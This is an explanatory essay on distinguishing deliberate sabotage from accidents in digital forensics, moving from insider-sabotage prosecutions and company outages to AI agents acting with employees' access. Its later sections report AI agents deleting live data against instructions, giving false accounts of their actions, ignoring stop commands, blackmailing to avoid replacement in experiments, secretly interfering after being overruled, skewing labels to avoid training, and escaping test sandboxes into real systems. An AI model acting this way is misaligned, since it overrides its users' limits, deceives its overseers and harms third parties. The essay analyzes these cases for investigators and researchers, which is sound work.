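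Oberlader and Verschuere report Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios for whole hypotheses. Their results were about 23 times more likely if irrelevant details caused bias than if they did not, and about six times more likely if the order made no difference than if it helped. The experiment tested only one part of Dror and Kukucka's method, on a task unlike reading logs, but its results are a reason to withhold irrelevant details from the examiner altogether where possible.

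Sunde sees a practical difficulty with withholding information, because it isn't always clear in advance what will be irrelevant in a digital investigation, and an examiner with too little context may not know what to look for. In the Friday case, an examiner who knew nothing about the approval system might never think to look for the missing approval.

A second examiner can also review the work, but vom Kolke, Sunde and Bjørkelo (2025), in *System Bias in the Interorganisational Environment of Digital Forensics*, say that peer review prevents bias only if it is blind. A reviewer who already knows the first examiner's conclusion may be persuaded by it. Sunde and Dror also suggest measuring examiners' performance by giving them fake cases without telling them the cases are fake. Vom Kolke and colleagues found few formal rules or practical measures for reducing bias in the countries they studied.

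Their work is part of Clarus, a European research project on communication in digital forensics. The University of Dundee's *Improved practices identified to strengthen criminal investigations* (2026) reports that the project found informal conversations, which often go undocumented, can create opportunities for bias. The project recommends keeping better track of them and agreeing on common terms. In the Friday case, the examiner would note the conversation over coffee in which a manager mentioned the administrator's temper. The examiner would also write "her account deleted the databases" until there was evidence that she had done it herself.

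## Sabotage prosecutions and documented accidents compared

American courts have dealt with several insiders who did what the Friday administrator may have done, and two technology companies have published detailed accounts of serious outages they caused by accident. In most of these cases somebody eventually settled the question of intent, so we can see in hindsight which evidence mattered.

### Timothy Lloyd at Omega Engineering

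Omega Engineering made heat probes and measuring devices in Bridgeport, New Jersey, for customers that included NASA and the US Navy. Timothy Lloyd ran its file server until August 1995, when the company demoted him. Omega fired him on July 10, 1996, after about 11 years of employment. Later that month, a program on the server deleted the software that ran Omega's manufacturing. The U.S. Department of Justice put the damage and lost business at more than $10 million. Computerworld's *Court reinstates guilty verdict on computer saboteur* also reports $2 million in reprogramming costs and, eventually, 80 layoffs.

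The sources disagree slightly about the date of the deletion. Prosecutors gave it as July 30, but Computerworld's *Jury Convicts Net Manager in Landmark Case* (2000) reports that the first worker to log on at the plant on the morning of July 31 set off the code. A trigger date of July 30 and a first login the next day would explain the difference. The government's announcement of the verdict says that the deletion came two weeks after the firing, but the dates it gives are 20 days apart, which matches the figure the U.S. Department of Justice (1998) gave when Lloyd was arraigned.

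Lloyd no longer worked at Omega when the files disappeared, so prosecutors had to show what he had done beforehand. His time records showed that he stayed late on February 21, April 21 and May 30, 1996. According to the trial evidence, he used those evenings to test the deletion program on the server, then restored the data so that nobody noticed.

Witnesses also testified that shortly before the attack he had moved the manufacturing programs from individual workstations to the central server, and that he had taken the backup tapes home and reformatted them. Many administrators centralize files, and keeping a backup off-site is sensible in case of fire. Reformatting the only backups is much harder to explain innocently, and the three tests are harder still, because someone who causes damage by accident does not test it beforehand.

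The tests began five months before Omega fired him, so the firing can't have given him the idea. The demotion might have, which would fit Moore and colleagues' model.

After 12 hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Lloyd of the sabotage but acquitted him of taking home about $50,000 worth of stolen Omega equipment. The judge set the verdict aside because a juror worried that television news about the Love Bug computer virus had influenced her. An appeals court reinstated the conviction in October 2001, and Lloyd went to prison, according to Computerworld's *Computer saboteur sentenced to federal prison*, which calls the case the first federal prosecution of computer sabotage.

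### Roger Duronio at UBS PaineWebber

Roger Duronio was a systems administrator at the brokerage UBS PaineWebber in New Jersey. He quit in February 2002 after complaining repeatedly about his salary and bonuses, according to PLANSPONSOR's *"Logic Bomb" Scheme Fizzles on Ex-UBS Worker* (2006). In March a logic bomb went off in the company's branch offices. Finextra's *UBS logic bomber gaoled for eight years* reports that he had planted it on about 1,000 of 1,500 networked computers. Prosecutors put the damage at more than $3 million.

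Finextra reports that Duronio built the logic bomb while he was still an employee, whereas PLANSPONSOR reports that he planted it after he quit. The order matters to an employer deciding whether to search for hidden code or close accounts faster. It matters less for judging intent, since a logic bomb is deliberate either way.

The most unusual evidence came from his brokerage records. Finextra reports that he paid over $21,000 for 318 put options on UBS shares in the month before the attack. A put option gives its holder the right to sell shares at a fixed price, so it gains value if the price falls. Buying one is legal and can be innocent. An employee with a lot of company stock might want insurance, and one who has just quit in disgust may think the company is badly run.

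But nobody could have altered the record of the purchase by tampering with the UBS network, and it also pointed to Duronio. If an intruder had planted the bomb using Duronio's account, the timing would have matched his bet only by coincidence. The bet also suggests that he expected and wanted serious damage, even though the UBS share price didn't fall and he lost his money.

In July 2006 a jury convicted him of computer sabotage and securities fraud. That December a judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison and ordered him to repay $3.1 million. He seems to have wanted both revenge and money.

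### Davis Lu at Eaton

Davis Lu worked as a software developer for a company based in Beachwood, Ohio, from 2007 to 2019. Slashdot's *Dev Gets 4 Years For Creating Kill Switch On Ex-Employer's Systems* identifies the company as the manufacturer Eaton. A reorganization in 2018 reduced his responsibilities and system access.

By August 4, 2019, Lu had introduced code that crashed servers and prevented logins, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The code created an infinite loop that kept starting new tasks without ending the old ones until the server ran out of resources. He also wrote code to delete coworkers' profiles.

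The "kill switch" was stronger evidence of sabotage than an infinite loop alone, which programmers often write by mistake. The switch checked whether Lu's account was still enabled in Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of users, and locked everyone out if it wasn't. When the company disabled his credentials on September 9, 2019, the switch affected thousands of users around the world. One government release says the company terminated him that day. Another, quoted in The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), says it placed him on leave and asked for his laptop.

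Disabling a departing employee's account can also cause failures that nobody intended. For example, a nightly job that runs under the account will stop. An investigator who knew only that the servers failed within minutes of Lu's departure should have considered this explanation first. The code made it untenable. Lu had named the function "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", and there would have been no reason for a program that merely depended on his account to lock out everyone else.

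Lu named other code "Hakai", a Japanese word for destruction, and "HunShui", which the department translates from Chinese as sleep or lethargy. These names are weak evidence of intent, because programmers often give their work silly names. His search history is stronger evidence. He had looked up ways to gain greater privileges than his account allowed, and prosecutors also cited searches on hiding running processes and deleting files quickly. A developer interested in security might make any one of these searches, but Lu made them while his own malicious code was causing the trouble, and he deleted data on the day he had to return his laptop.

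TechNadu's *Chinese National Sentenced to Four Years for Kill-Switch Code Deployment* reports his conviction at trial in March 2025. In August, a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The government put the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, far below Omega's.

### Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter

The twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosted data for some of them. Both had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. When the company discovered Sohaib's conviction, it fired both of them in an online meeting on February 18, 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) sets out what prosecutors alleged happened next:

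| Time | Alleged event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | The company fires the brothers and disables Sohaib's account |
| 4:55 | Sohaib tries to connect and fails. Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
| 4:56 | Muneeb blocks other users from an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 | He deletes a Department of Homeland Security database |
| 4:59 | He asks an AI tool how to clear the logs |
| 5:14 | Sohaib predicts a raid, and Muneeb says he will clean up |
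| 5:44 | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear all event logs from a Windows server |
| 5:52 | The deletions end, after about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 | He copies about 1,805 files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to a USB drive |

According to the indictment, Muneeb deleted the databases in 56 minutes, an average of one every 35 seconds. The government's later announcement of Sohaib's conviction conflicts with this, describing the deletions as taking place over "several hours".

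Blocking other users, one of the steps in the timeline, is weaker evidence of sabotage than it may seem. Microsoft's SQL Server will not delete a database that someone is using, so an administrator doing approved work often blocks connections first. The blocking resembles the disabled backups in the Friday case.

The 4:59 question has no such innocent explanation. The indictment quotes it as "how do i clear system logs from SQL servers after deleting databases", which mentions deleting databases rather than a routine reason for clearing logs, such as a full disk. Prosecutors also say that somebody wiped both brothers' work laptops three days later by reinstalling the operating systems.

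Access logs alone would reveal little of Sohaib's part because his own connection failed. The case against him relied more on what he said and on an earlier incident. On February 1, more than two weeks before the firing, Muneeb asked him for the password of someone who had filed a complaint through the EEOC's website. Sohaib looked it up in the database and gave it to him, and somebody then used it to log in to that person's email account. The brothers were misusing their access before they lost their jobs, so a grievance about the firing can't explain everything they did.

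Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The indictment also accuses him of stealing tax agency records and of identity theft. The department doesn't list those charges among his pleas, and they remain allegations.

Sohaib signed a plea agreement and a statement of facts on the same day, but changed his mind partway through the plea hearing. He later argued that the statement should be kept out of his trial because he had felt coerced, mainly by watching his brother plead guilty. The judge found that watching the plea could not have influenced his signature, because he had signed before it began. *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026) allowed the jury to see the statement with all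 mention of the abandoned plea removed.

On May 7, 2026, jurors convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and illegally possessing a firearm. He faces up to 21 years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, which gave September 9 as his sentencing date. The department's list of court dates, updated in July, lists one sentencing hearing, on December 16, without naming either brother. As of early December, there appears to be no public report of a sentence for either man.

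### GitLab deletes its own database

GitLab runs a service where programmers store and share code. Late on January 31, 2017, one of its engineers deleted most of the company's main production database. An investigator with only the logs would have had good reason to suspect sabotage, because the deletion happened at night, it hit the company's most valuable database, and staff found no regular backups.

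GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives more detail. The company kept a primary database server and a secondary that continuously copied it. Heavy traffic had broken the copying, and several attempts to restart it had failed. The copying program seemed to hang without an error message. The engineer thought leftover files on the secondary might be the problem and decided to empty its data directory, but ran the command on the primary instead. He noticed within a second or two and stopped it, but about 300 gigabytes had already been deleted.

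In Reason's terms this was a slip, because the plan was to empty a different server. He was typing such a destructive command as part of the repair. The servers' names, which began with "db1" and "db2", differed by a single character. According to notes GitLab's staff kept during the incident, the engineer had been about to stop work for the night when the copying failed.

GitLab's backups were missing because the backup program was too old to work with the database and had been failing for some time. It sent warnings by email, but the mail system rejected them. GitLab had also never turned on disk snapshots, another kind of backup, for its database servers. At Omega, the tapes were useless because Lloyd had reformatted them. An investigator who finds that backups are missing therefore needs to know when they stopped working and who, if anyone, stopped them.

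About six hours before the deletion, the engineer had manually copied the production database to test something unrelated. GitLab restored its service from that copy, which was the only good backup. A saboteur would be unlikely to make such a copy hours before an attack.

GitLab told its users what had happened that night, published its working notes during the repair and streamed the recovery on video. The service was down for about 18 hours. The company estimated that it had lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. One of its planned fixes was to make the command prompt show more clearly which server an engineer was using.

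### Amazon removes too many servers

Four weeks later, on February 28, 2017, an Amazon employee accidentally disrupted S3, the storage service that many websites use to keep their files. The team was trying to find out why S3's billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 a.m. Pacific time, the employee followed an established written procedure to take a few servers out of use, but mistyped part of the command and removed many more.

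Amazon's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), published within days of the outage, explains why one typing error had such large effects. The tool in which the error was made let people remove too many servers too quickly and did not require a minimum number to stay running. Some of the removed servers supported the index that S3 uses to find stored files, and Amazon had not fully restarted that system in its larger regions for years. Recovery took until 1:54 p.m. Amazon then made the tool remove servers more slowly and added a minimum.

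For the first two hours, Amazon's public status page did not show the affected services as down because the tool for updating it depended on S3. The incorrect status could easily have passed for concealment. Staff posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the page instead.

GitLab and Amazon would both rather have customers blame an honest mistake than a saboteur on staff, and no court tested either company's account. GitLab's is more convincing because its staff recorded much of the evidence publicly during the incident, before anyone had time to tidy it. Outsiders mostly have to take Amazon's word for what its employee meant to type, although the repairs to the tool are consistent with its account.

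### Terry Childs and San Francisco's passwords

Terry Childs, a network engineer, built and ran FiberWAN, the network that carried much of San Francisco's government traffic. At a meeting on July 9, 2008, managers told him they were reassigning him and asked for the passwords. He gave them some that didn't work. Police arrested him on July 12. He refused to give up the passwords until July 21, when Mayor Gavin Newsom visited him in jail and Childs gave them to him.

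The network ran normally for all 12 days, but the city could not administer it. Childs had also configured some of the equipment to keep its settings only in temporary memory, so a power cut would have erased them.

Prosecutors argued that the man was making himself impossible to replace. They said he knew his managers were entitled to the passwords, gave them false ones, and had set up the equipment so that anyone who tried to reset it would bring down part of the network.

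The defense accepted most of these facts but interpreted them differently. City policy prohibited employees from sharing passwords, and some people in the room and on the speakerphone should not have heard them. Childs thought his managers were not competent to run the network and that the mayor was the right person to tell. Keeping settings in temporary memory also has a security purpose, because they are erased if an intruder unplugs a device to steal it.

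Before the trial, a judge dismissed three other charges about modems connected to the network. In April 2010 the jury convicted Childs on the remaining charge, and he received four years in prison. A judge later ordered him to pay the city almost $1.5 million, mostly for the work of regaining control of the network and checking it. In *People v. Childs* (2013), a California appeals court rejected his argument that the law was meant for outside hackers, not employees with authorized access.

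The verdict doesn't settle which side was right about Childs's motive, because the law he broke doesn't require intent to harm. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" denies computer services to an authorized user. Jason Chilton, a juror who was himself a network engineer, said afterward that the city's managers had handled the situation badly but that Childs had known what he was doing, which could be true whether or not he meant harm.

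### What separated the cases

| Case | Harm | Beforehand | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd | More than $10 million | Tested the deletion three times, reformatted the backups | Had hidden the tests by restoring the data |
| Duronio | More than $3 million | Planted code, bet on a fall in the share price | Stood trial and lost |
| Lu | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Wrote code tied to his own account | Deleted data before returning his laptop |
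| Akhters | About 96 government databases | Misused a password, but no known preparation for the deletions | Asked how to clear logs, and someone wiped the laptops |
| GitLab | 18 hours offline, some data lost for good | Was repairing the database, had just copied it | Told the public the same night |
| Amazon | More than four hours of disruption | Was following a written repair procedure | Published an explanation within days |
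| Childs | No outage, 12 days without control | Set equipment to lose its settings in a power cut | Gave false passwords, then told the mayor |

In these cases, the amount of damage is not a guide to intent. Cyence, a company that models financial risk, estimated that the Amazon outage cost large American companies $150 million, roughly 15 times the loss at Omega and hundreds of times the loss Lu caused. Childs caused no interruption but got the same prison sentence as Lu. Damage depends heavily on what the account could reach and whether the backups worked, which have little to do with what the person wanted.

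Preparation was a better indicator of intent. Lloyd, Duronio and Lu all did things weeks or months ahead that made sense only if they wanted the damage. But the Akhter deletions began about six minutes after the firing, apparently without preparation. An investigator who required evidence of preparation would have failed to recognize one of the largest deletions in the group as sabotage. In that case, the attempts to hide the evidence and the spoken remark about a raid were more informative.

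Both accidents were disclosed promptly, but prompt disclosure may depend as much on the employer as on the employee. GitLab habitually worked in public. At a company that fires people for mistakes, an engineer who made the same slip might have gone home without reporting it, and would have looked much guiltier the next morning.

These are also unusually clear cases. Prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so they have strong reason to prefer cases with obvious evidence of intent, such as a function the defendant named after himself, over a single deleted database followed by an apology. Companies are more willing to publish an account of an incident when they are sure it was an accident. Ambiguous incidents, in which an employee had both a grudge and a plausible excuse, mostly end in a quiet resignation or a warning and leave no public record to compare.

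A careful saboteur could wait for a real repair, run the wrong command once and report it immediately. GitLab would have found it very hard to tell this person from its engineer using the evidence it had that night, apart from the copy made in the afternoon.

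## AI agents given an employee's access

GitLab's engineer typed the command himself, but an administrator today may ask an AI agent to free up disk space and let it choose the commands. The agent needs access to the servers to do this, which the administrator often provides.

In the simplest arrangement, an agent runs on an employee's computer with her permissions. A post on the website of ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, calls this inherited access one of the biggest risks with agents. The training company QA sponsored the post. Some users also switch on an automatic mode, so the agent no longer asks for approval before each step.

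Other agents run under a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. Several agents may share one. An agent can also act through connected tools, such as an email or database connector with its own stored credentials. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) also mentions the possibility that an agent creates its own account.

### Whose action the log records

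When an agent works with an employee's permissions, its activity "reads as the user", according to the security vendor Nebulock. The computer's records show that the user started the agent. The agent's requests carry the user's token, a digital pass that systems accept in place of a password, and it uses only data the user could already reach.

In the Friday case, the database log would therefore show the same username, laptop address and deletion commands whether the administrator or her agent had issued them. Records showing that she was at the laptop wouldn't help much either, because she could have been answering email while the agent worked.

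The laptop's operating system may have recorded which program started which, so an investigator might find that the deletion command came from a process the agent had launched. The database server usually has no such record. A company can make an agent's actions easier to identify by giving each agent its own account, and the QA post warns of an "attribution gap" where it doesn't. But a separate account would show only that the agent deleted the databases, not whether somebody had told it to.

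### Four explanations for an agent's deletion

The explanations for the Friday deletions have rough equivalents when an agent carried them out:

| Explanation | Closest human case | In the deleted databases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An honest or careless error | The agent sets out to delete test databases and connects to the live server |
| The user's instruction | An employee who does what a manager asks | The administrator tells the agent to delete the customer data |
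| Prompt injection | Social engineering | A support ticket that the agent reads contains hidden text telling it to delete the databases |
| Misalignment | A knowing violation or sabotage | The agent has read that it needs approval, and deletes them anyway |

If the administrator gave the order, the investigator mainly needs to establish her state of mind, and the agent's transcript may be the best evidence of it. Her instruction could also have been vague, such as "Free up some space", which might lead an agent to delete databases that she would never have chosen.

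Prompt injection means planting text in something the agent will read, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed, allowed an email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. The attacker needs no password, as when phishing an employee. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from genuine requests, or may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The public information doesn't settle which.

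Misalignment is a model's tendency to act against what its developers or users intend, as distinct from a lack of skill. The term covers a wide range of conduct. For example, an agent that skips an approval step to finish a job is more like an administrator in a hurry than a saboteur.

DTEX, an insider risk vendor, sorts AI incidents by whether the person is malicious and whether the agent is malicious or manipulated. A malicious person may use a malicious or manipulated agent, or a benign one. A well-meaning person may rely on an agent that someone has manipulated, or on a benign one that causes harm through excessive permissions. The scheme has no category for a well-meaning person whose agent misbehaves because of its own tendencies.

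### The Replit agent and the empty database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He described what he wanted in ordinary language and the agent wrote the code. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies.

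Lemkin had declared a freeze on code and actions. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent's directives included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." SaaStr says he gave eleven warnings about the freeze in capital letters. But a Register report reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes him on the eleven warnings right after he complains that the agent had invented a database of 4,000 fictional people. Although it is therefore unclear exactly what the warnings prohibited, the freeze was clear enough.

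The agent changed its account of what had happened. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes the agent's first message, which suggested that something had "cleared the data" since Lemkin last logged in. The agent then wrote that it had run a command called "db:push" without permission because it had panicked. Developers usually use a command with that name to make a database's structure match their code, so the data loss may have been a side effect.

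A model can produce a plausible apology without reliable access to what caused its behavior, so the agent's confession is not reliable testimony about its state of mind. An investigator would do better to check the sequence of events. SaaStr says the agent "panicked" after its database queries came back empty. If so, the database already seemed empty before the destructive command ran, which needs an explanation.

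The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data because it had destroyed every version. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but this false claim made the damage look worse than it was. SaaStr also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, although The Stack found the feature described in the company's "quick start" guide. Ignorance seems a more likely explanation for the false claim than concealment. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that if he had known then what he now knew about AI, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

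Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was separating development databases from live ones. Lemkin hadn't realized that his app used a single database for both. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says Replit's design offered no way to enforce it. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent was trying to hurt SaaStr, but it may have knowingly broken a rule.

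### The OpenClaw agent and the inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home. In February 2026 she asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Willison (2026) quotes her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to."

The agent started moving old email to the trash. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing, and in the next three minutes she sent three messages telling it to stop. It carried on until she ran to the computer and stopped it there.

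Yue blamed compaction, in which the agent's software replaces the earlier part of a conversation with a summary once the conversation is too long for the model to take in at once. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she said the agent lost her instruction in the process. In Reason's terms, losing the instruction would be a lapse, although it happened in software rather than in a person's memory.

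When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Landymore reports this exchange in *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake*, along with the agent's apology and its promise that it wouldn't happen again. The reply conflicts with her explanation, because an agent can't knowingly break a rule missing from the text it is working from. The agent could have found the instruction in the chat history afterward, or simply agreed with what her question implied.

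Compaction also doesn't explain why the stop messages failed, because Yue sent them after the deletions had begun. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its task. Or the model may have received them and continued, which would be much more worrying. To find out which, an investigator would need the exact text that the model received before each command.

Even the amount of damage is uncertain. The agent wrote that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it reportedly tried to delete them.

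### Models cornered in a fictional company

In June 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published experiments on whether models would harm an employer on purpose. It called this behavior agentic misalignment and presented it as a possible insider threat.

The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), each model had a harmless business goal, sensitive information and the ability to send emails. The researchers then gave each model a reason to misbehave, such as a change in the company's direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

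In the best-known scenario, the model learned from company emails that an engineer planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. It could accept being replaced or try blackmail. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to cancel an emergency alert and let an executive die.

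These figures do not measure how often agents blackmail real employers. Anthropic acknowledged that it had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real workplaces offer more alternatives. It called the emergency scenario "extremely contrived." Willison (2026) quotes a member of its alignment team as later saying that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers, with results "visceral enough to land with people." That aim helps to explain why the scenario is so dramatic, though it doesn't make the results false.

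Another objection, which Anthropic's later research partly supports, is that the models were playing a part. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continued it the way fiction about AI often goes. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

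Anthropic's original researchers wrote that the models had "calculated" harmful conduct as the best path. This is compatible with role-play, since a character in a story can calculate too. The Next Web (2026) argues that role-play is a poor defense because the harm is the same. That is true for a blackmailed engineer, but the cause still matters to a developer, who has to decide what to change in the training.

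### What later models do

The Next Web reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the agentic misalignment test. A zero is less reassuring if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios, as Anthropic did with Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They found that teaching models to explain why some actions were better than others improved their behavior more broadly.

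In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in simulated workplaces. They distinguish agentic misalignment from harmful compliance, in which a model follows a harmful request. In one scenario, a fictional founder wants to hide a payment to himself from investors. GPT-5.5 altered company records for him in 13 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one.

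In another scenario, a model working at an AI company objects to an experiment, but its manager restricts its posting rights and the experiment goes ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs and openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once. The other ten models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, although many did so openly. The sequence of objection, sanction and sabotage looks much like the CERT model of a disgruntled employee, but the researchers scripted the events that led up to the sabotage.

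With only 20 runs, Gemini's underlying rate of secret interference in this scenario could plausibly be from about 34% to 74%. Lynch and colleagues also refined the scenario using Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the results aren't a fair way to rank models. Gemini wrote in 12 of the 20 runs that it might be in a test. It interfered secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but that difference is too small to show whether suspecting a test affected its behavior.

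Lynch and colleagues judge whether a model made an ordinary mistake or acted knowingly by considering what it appeared to believe, what alternatives it had, what it wrote in its reasoning, and whether it behaved differently when they changed the situation. One experiment shows how useful changing the situation can be. Models had to label transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, so "non-compliant" was always the correct label. Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74% of calls when the prompt said that trainers would use that label to discourage such refusals, but in only 3% when the prompt reversed the consequence.

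A model that had merely misunderstood the task should have made about as many errors either way. The change in the error rate is strong evidence that the consequence influenced the label, even if nothing the model wrote about its reasons can be trusted.

### Whether an agent's intent matters

Some security firms think asking about an agent's intent is a distraction. DTEX writes that agents "do not form grievance or intent" and that the problem is the authority companies give them. Nebulock lists incidents in which it attributes the damage to access, including one in April 2026 when a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of the company PocketOS. DTEX sells monitoring software and Nebulock sells security services, so both benefit if customers see agents as an access problem.

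Their advice is sound for preventing harm. If Lemkin's agent had been unable to reach the live database, his data would have been safe whether the cause was a mistake, a planted instruction or misalignment. But one item on Nebulock's list doesn't fit its argument. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its newest model had worked around blocked commands and sandboxes (environments meant to isolate a program) in fewer than 0.01% of cases. In those cases the model was getting past limits on its access, so its permissions can't fully explain why it tried.

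*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for a misaligned agent with no outside attacker. It compares such an agent to an employee who seems loyal but has learned a slightly wrong version of the organization's goals. The survey claims that no test before deployment can detect this threat, but only because it defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly in tests. Researchers have often found misalignment in tests, as Anthropic did with Claude 4.

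This side has commercial interests too. The law firm DLA Piper describes misaligned agents as insider threats and recommends that companies get expert legal advice, a service it sells. Anthropic sells models and competes partly on their safety.

After an incident, the remedy depends on the cause, as it does with employees. If planted text misled the agent, the company needs to remove the text and check what else it affected. If the software lost an instruction, the company needs to fix the software. If the model tends to ignore approval rules when they block its task, replacing the agent with another copy of the same model won't help, and other companies using that model need to know. An investigator can identify the cause without deciding whether an agent can feel resentment.

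### The records an investigation needs

Ezell and colleagues borrow from aviation and other industries that investigate accidents as chains of causes. They look for three kinds of cause in an AI incident:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular job, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page containing planted instructions.
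- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose sensibly or carry out the choice correctly. The term doesn't assume that the agent has a humanlike mind.

To test these possibilities, an investigator needs more than an access log:

| Record | What it should contain | What it could show in the Friday case |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All instructions, everything the agent read, its written reasoning and its actions, with times | Whether the administrator asked for the deletions or a support ticket contained planted text |
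| System documentation and access | The exact model version and settings, recent changes, and a way to run the same system again | Whether a recent update changed its behavior |
| Tool information | What each tool could do, how the agent got access to it, and any errors | Whether the database tool was pointing at the live server |

The written reasoning may be incomplete, so rerunning the incident can also help. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers make this possible in serious cases. A rerun requires the same model version and surrounding software.

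These records may not last long. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also agreed to keep nothing for some approved customers. If the Friday administrator's company noticed the deletions after six weeks, the developer's copy of the transcript could already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation needs more time or when the agent does risky work, such as making purchases. Because the logs can contain private information, the researchers recommend publishing only redacted versions and giving investigators the rest on request.

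Public incident databases rely largely on news reports and voluntary submissions, which seldom include such records. Developers have much better information but, as Ezell and colleagues note, little incentive to share some of what they find. Anthropic was in this position in 2026, when it investigated break-ins by its own Claude models.

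## The 2026 break-ins by Claude models and the change of verdict

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had got into a real organization's systems. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, which the first search had missed.

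The models were outsiders to the organizations they broke into. To Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, they were more like employees who use their employer's equipment to break into another organization, because the two companies had given them the job, the tools and the network connection. Anthropic had to decide whether the models had known what they were doing.

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, where a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". According to the instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the exercise machines could reach the open internet. Neither company noticed for months. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

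| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Failed to find the flag, then found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, expecting the fictional company to install it | Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter a database | The session timed out |
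| An internal research model | Lost its target when the machine shut down automatically, and went looking for it | Broke into an unrelated company's system and downloaded files | It recognized a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally made its target unreachable and could not abort the task | Took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | It used up its computing allowance |

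The July report calls the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious of the first three, because the model reached several hundred rows of the company's live data. The malicious package did less damage than it might have. The public registry removed it within an hour, and Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security vendors that install new packages to inspect them.

### The July verdict

Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model and gives it tools.) Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access and asked them to break into something. The models repeatedly wrote in their chain of thought that the systems they encountered were simulated, and Anthropic thought this belief was arguably reasonable.

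That view has considerable merit. Suppose the Friday administrator's manager had told her the server was a training copy and asked her to practice deleting databases. If the server turned out to be live, most people would blame the manager.

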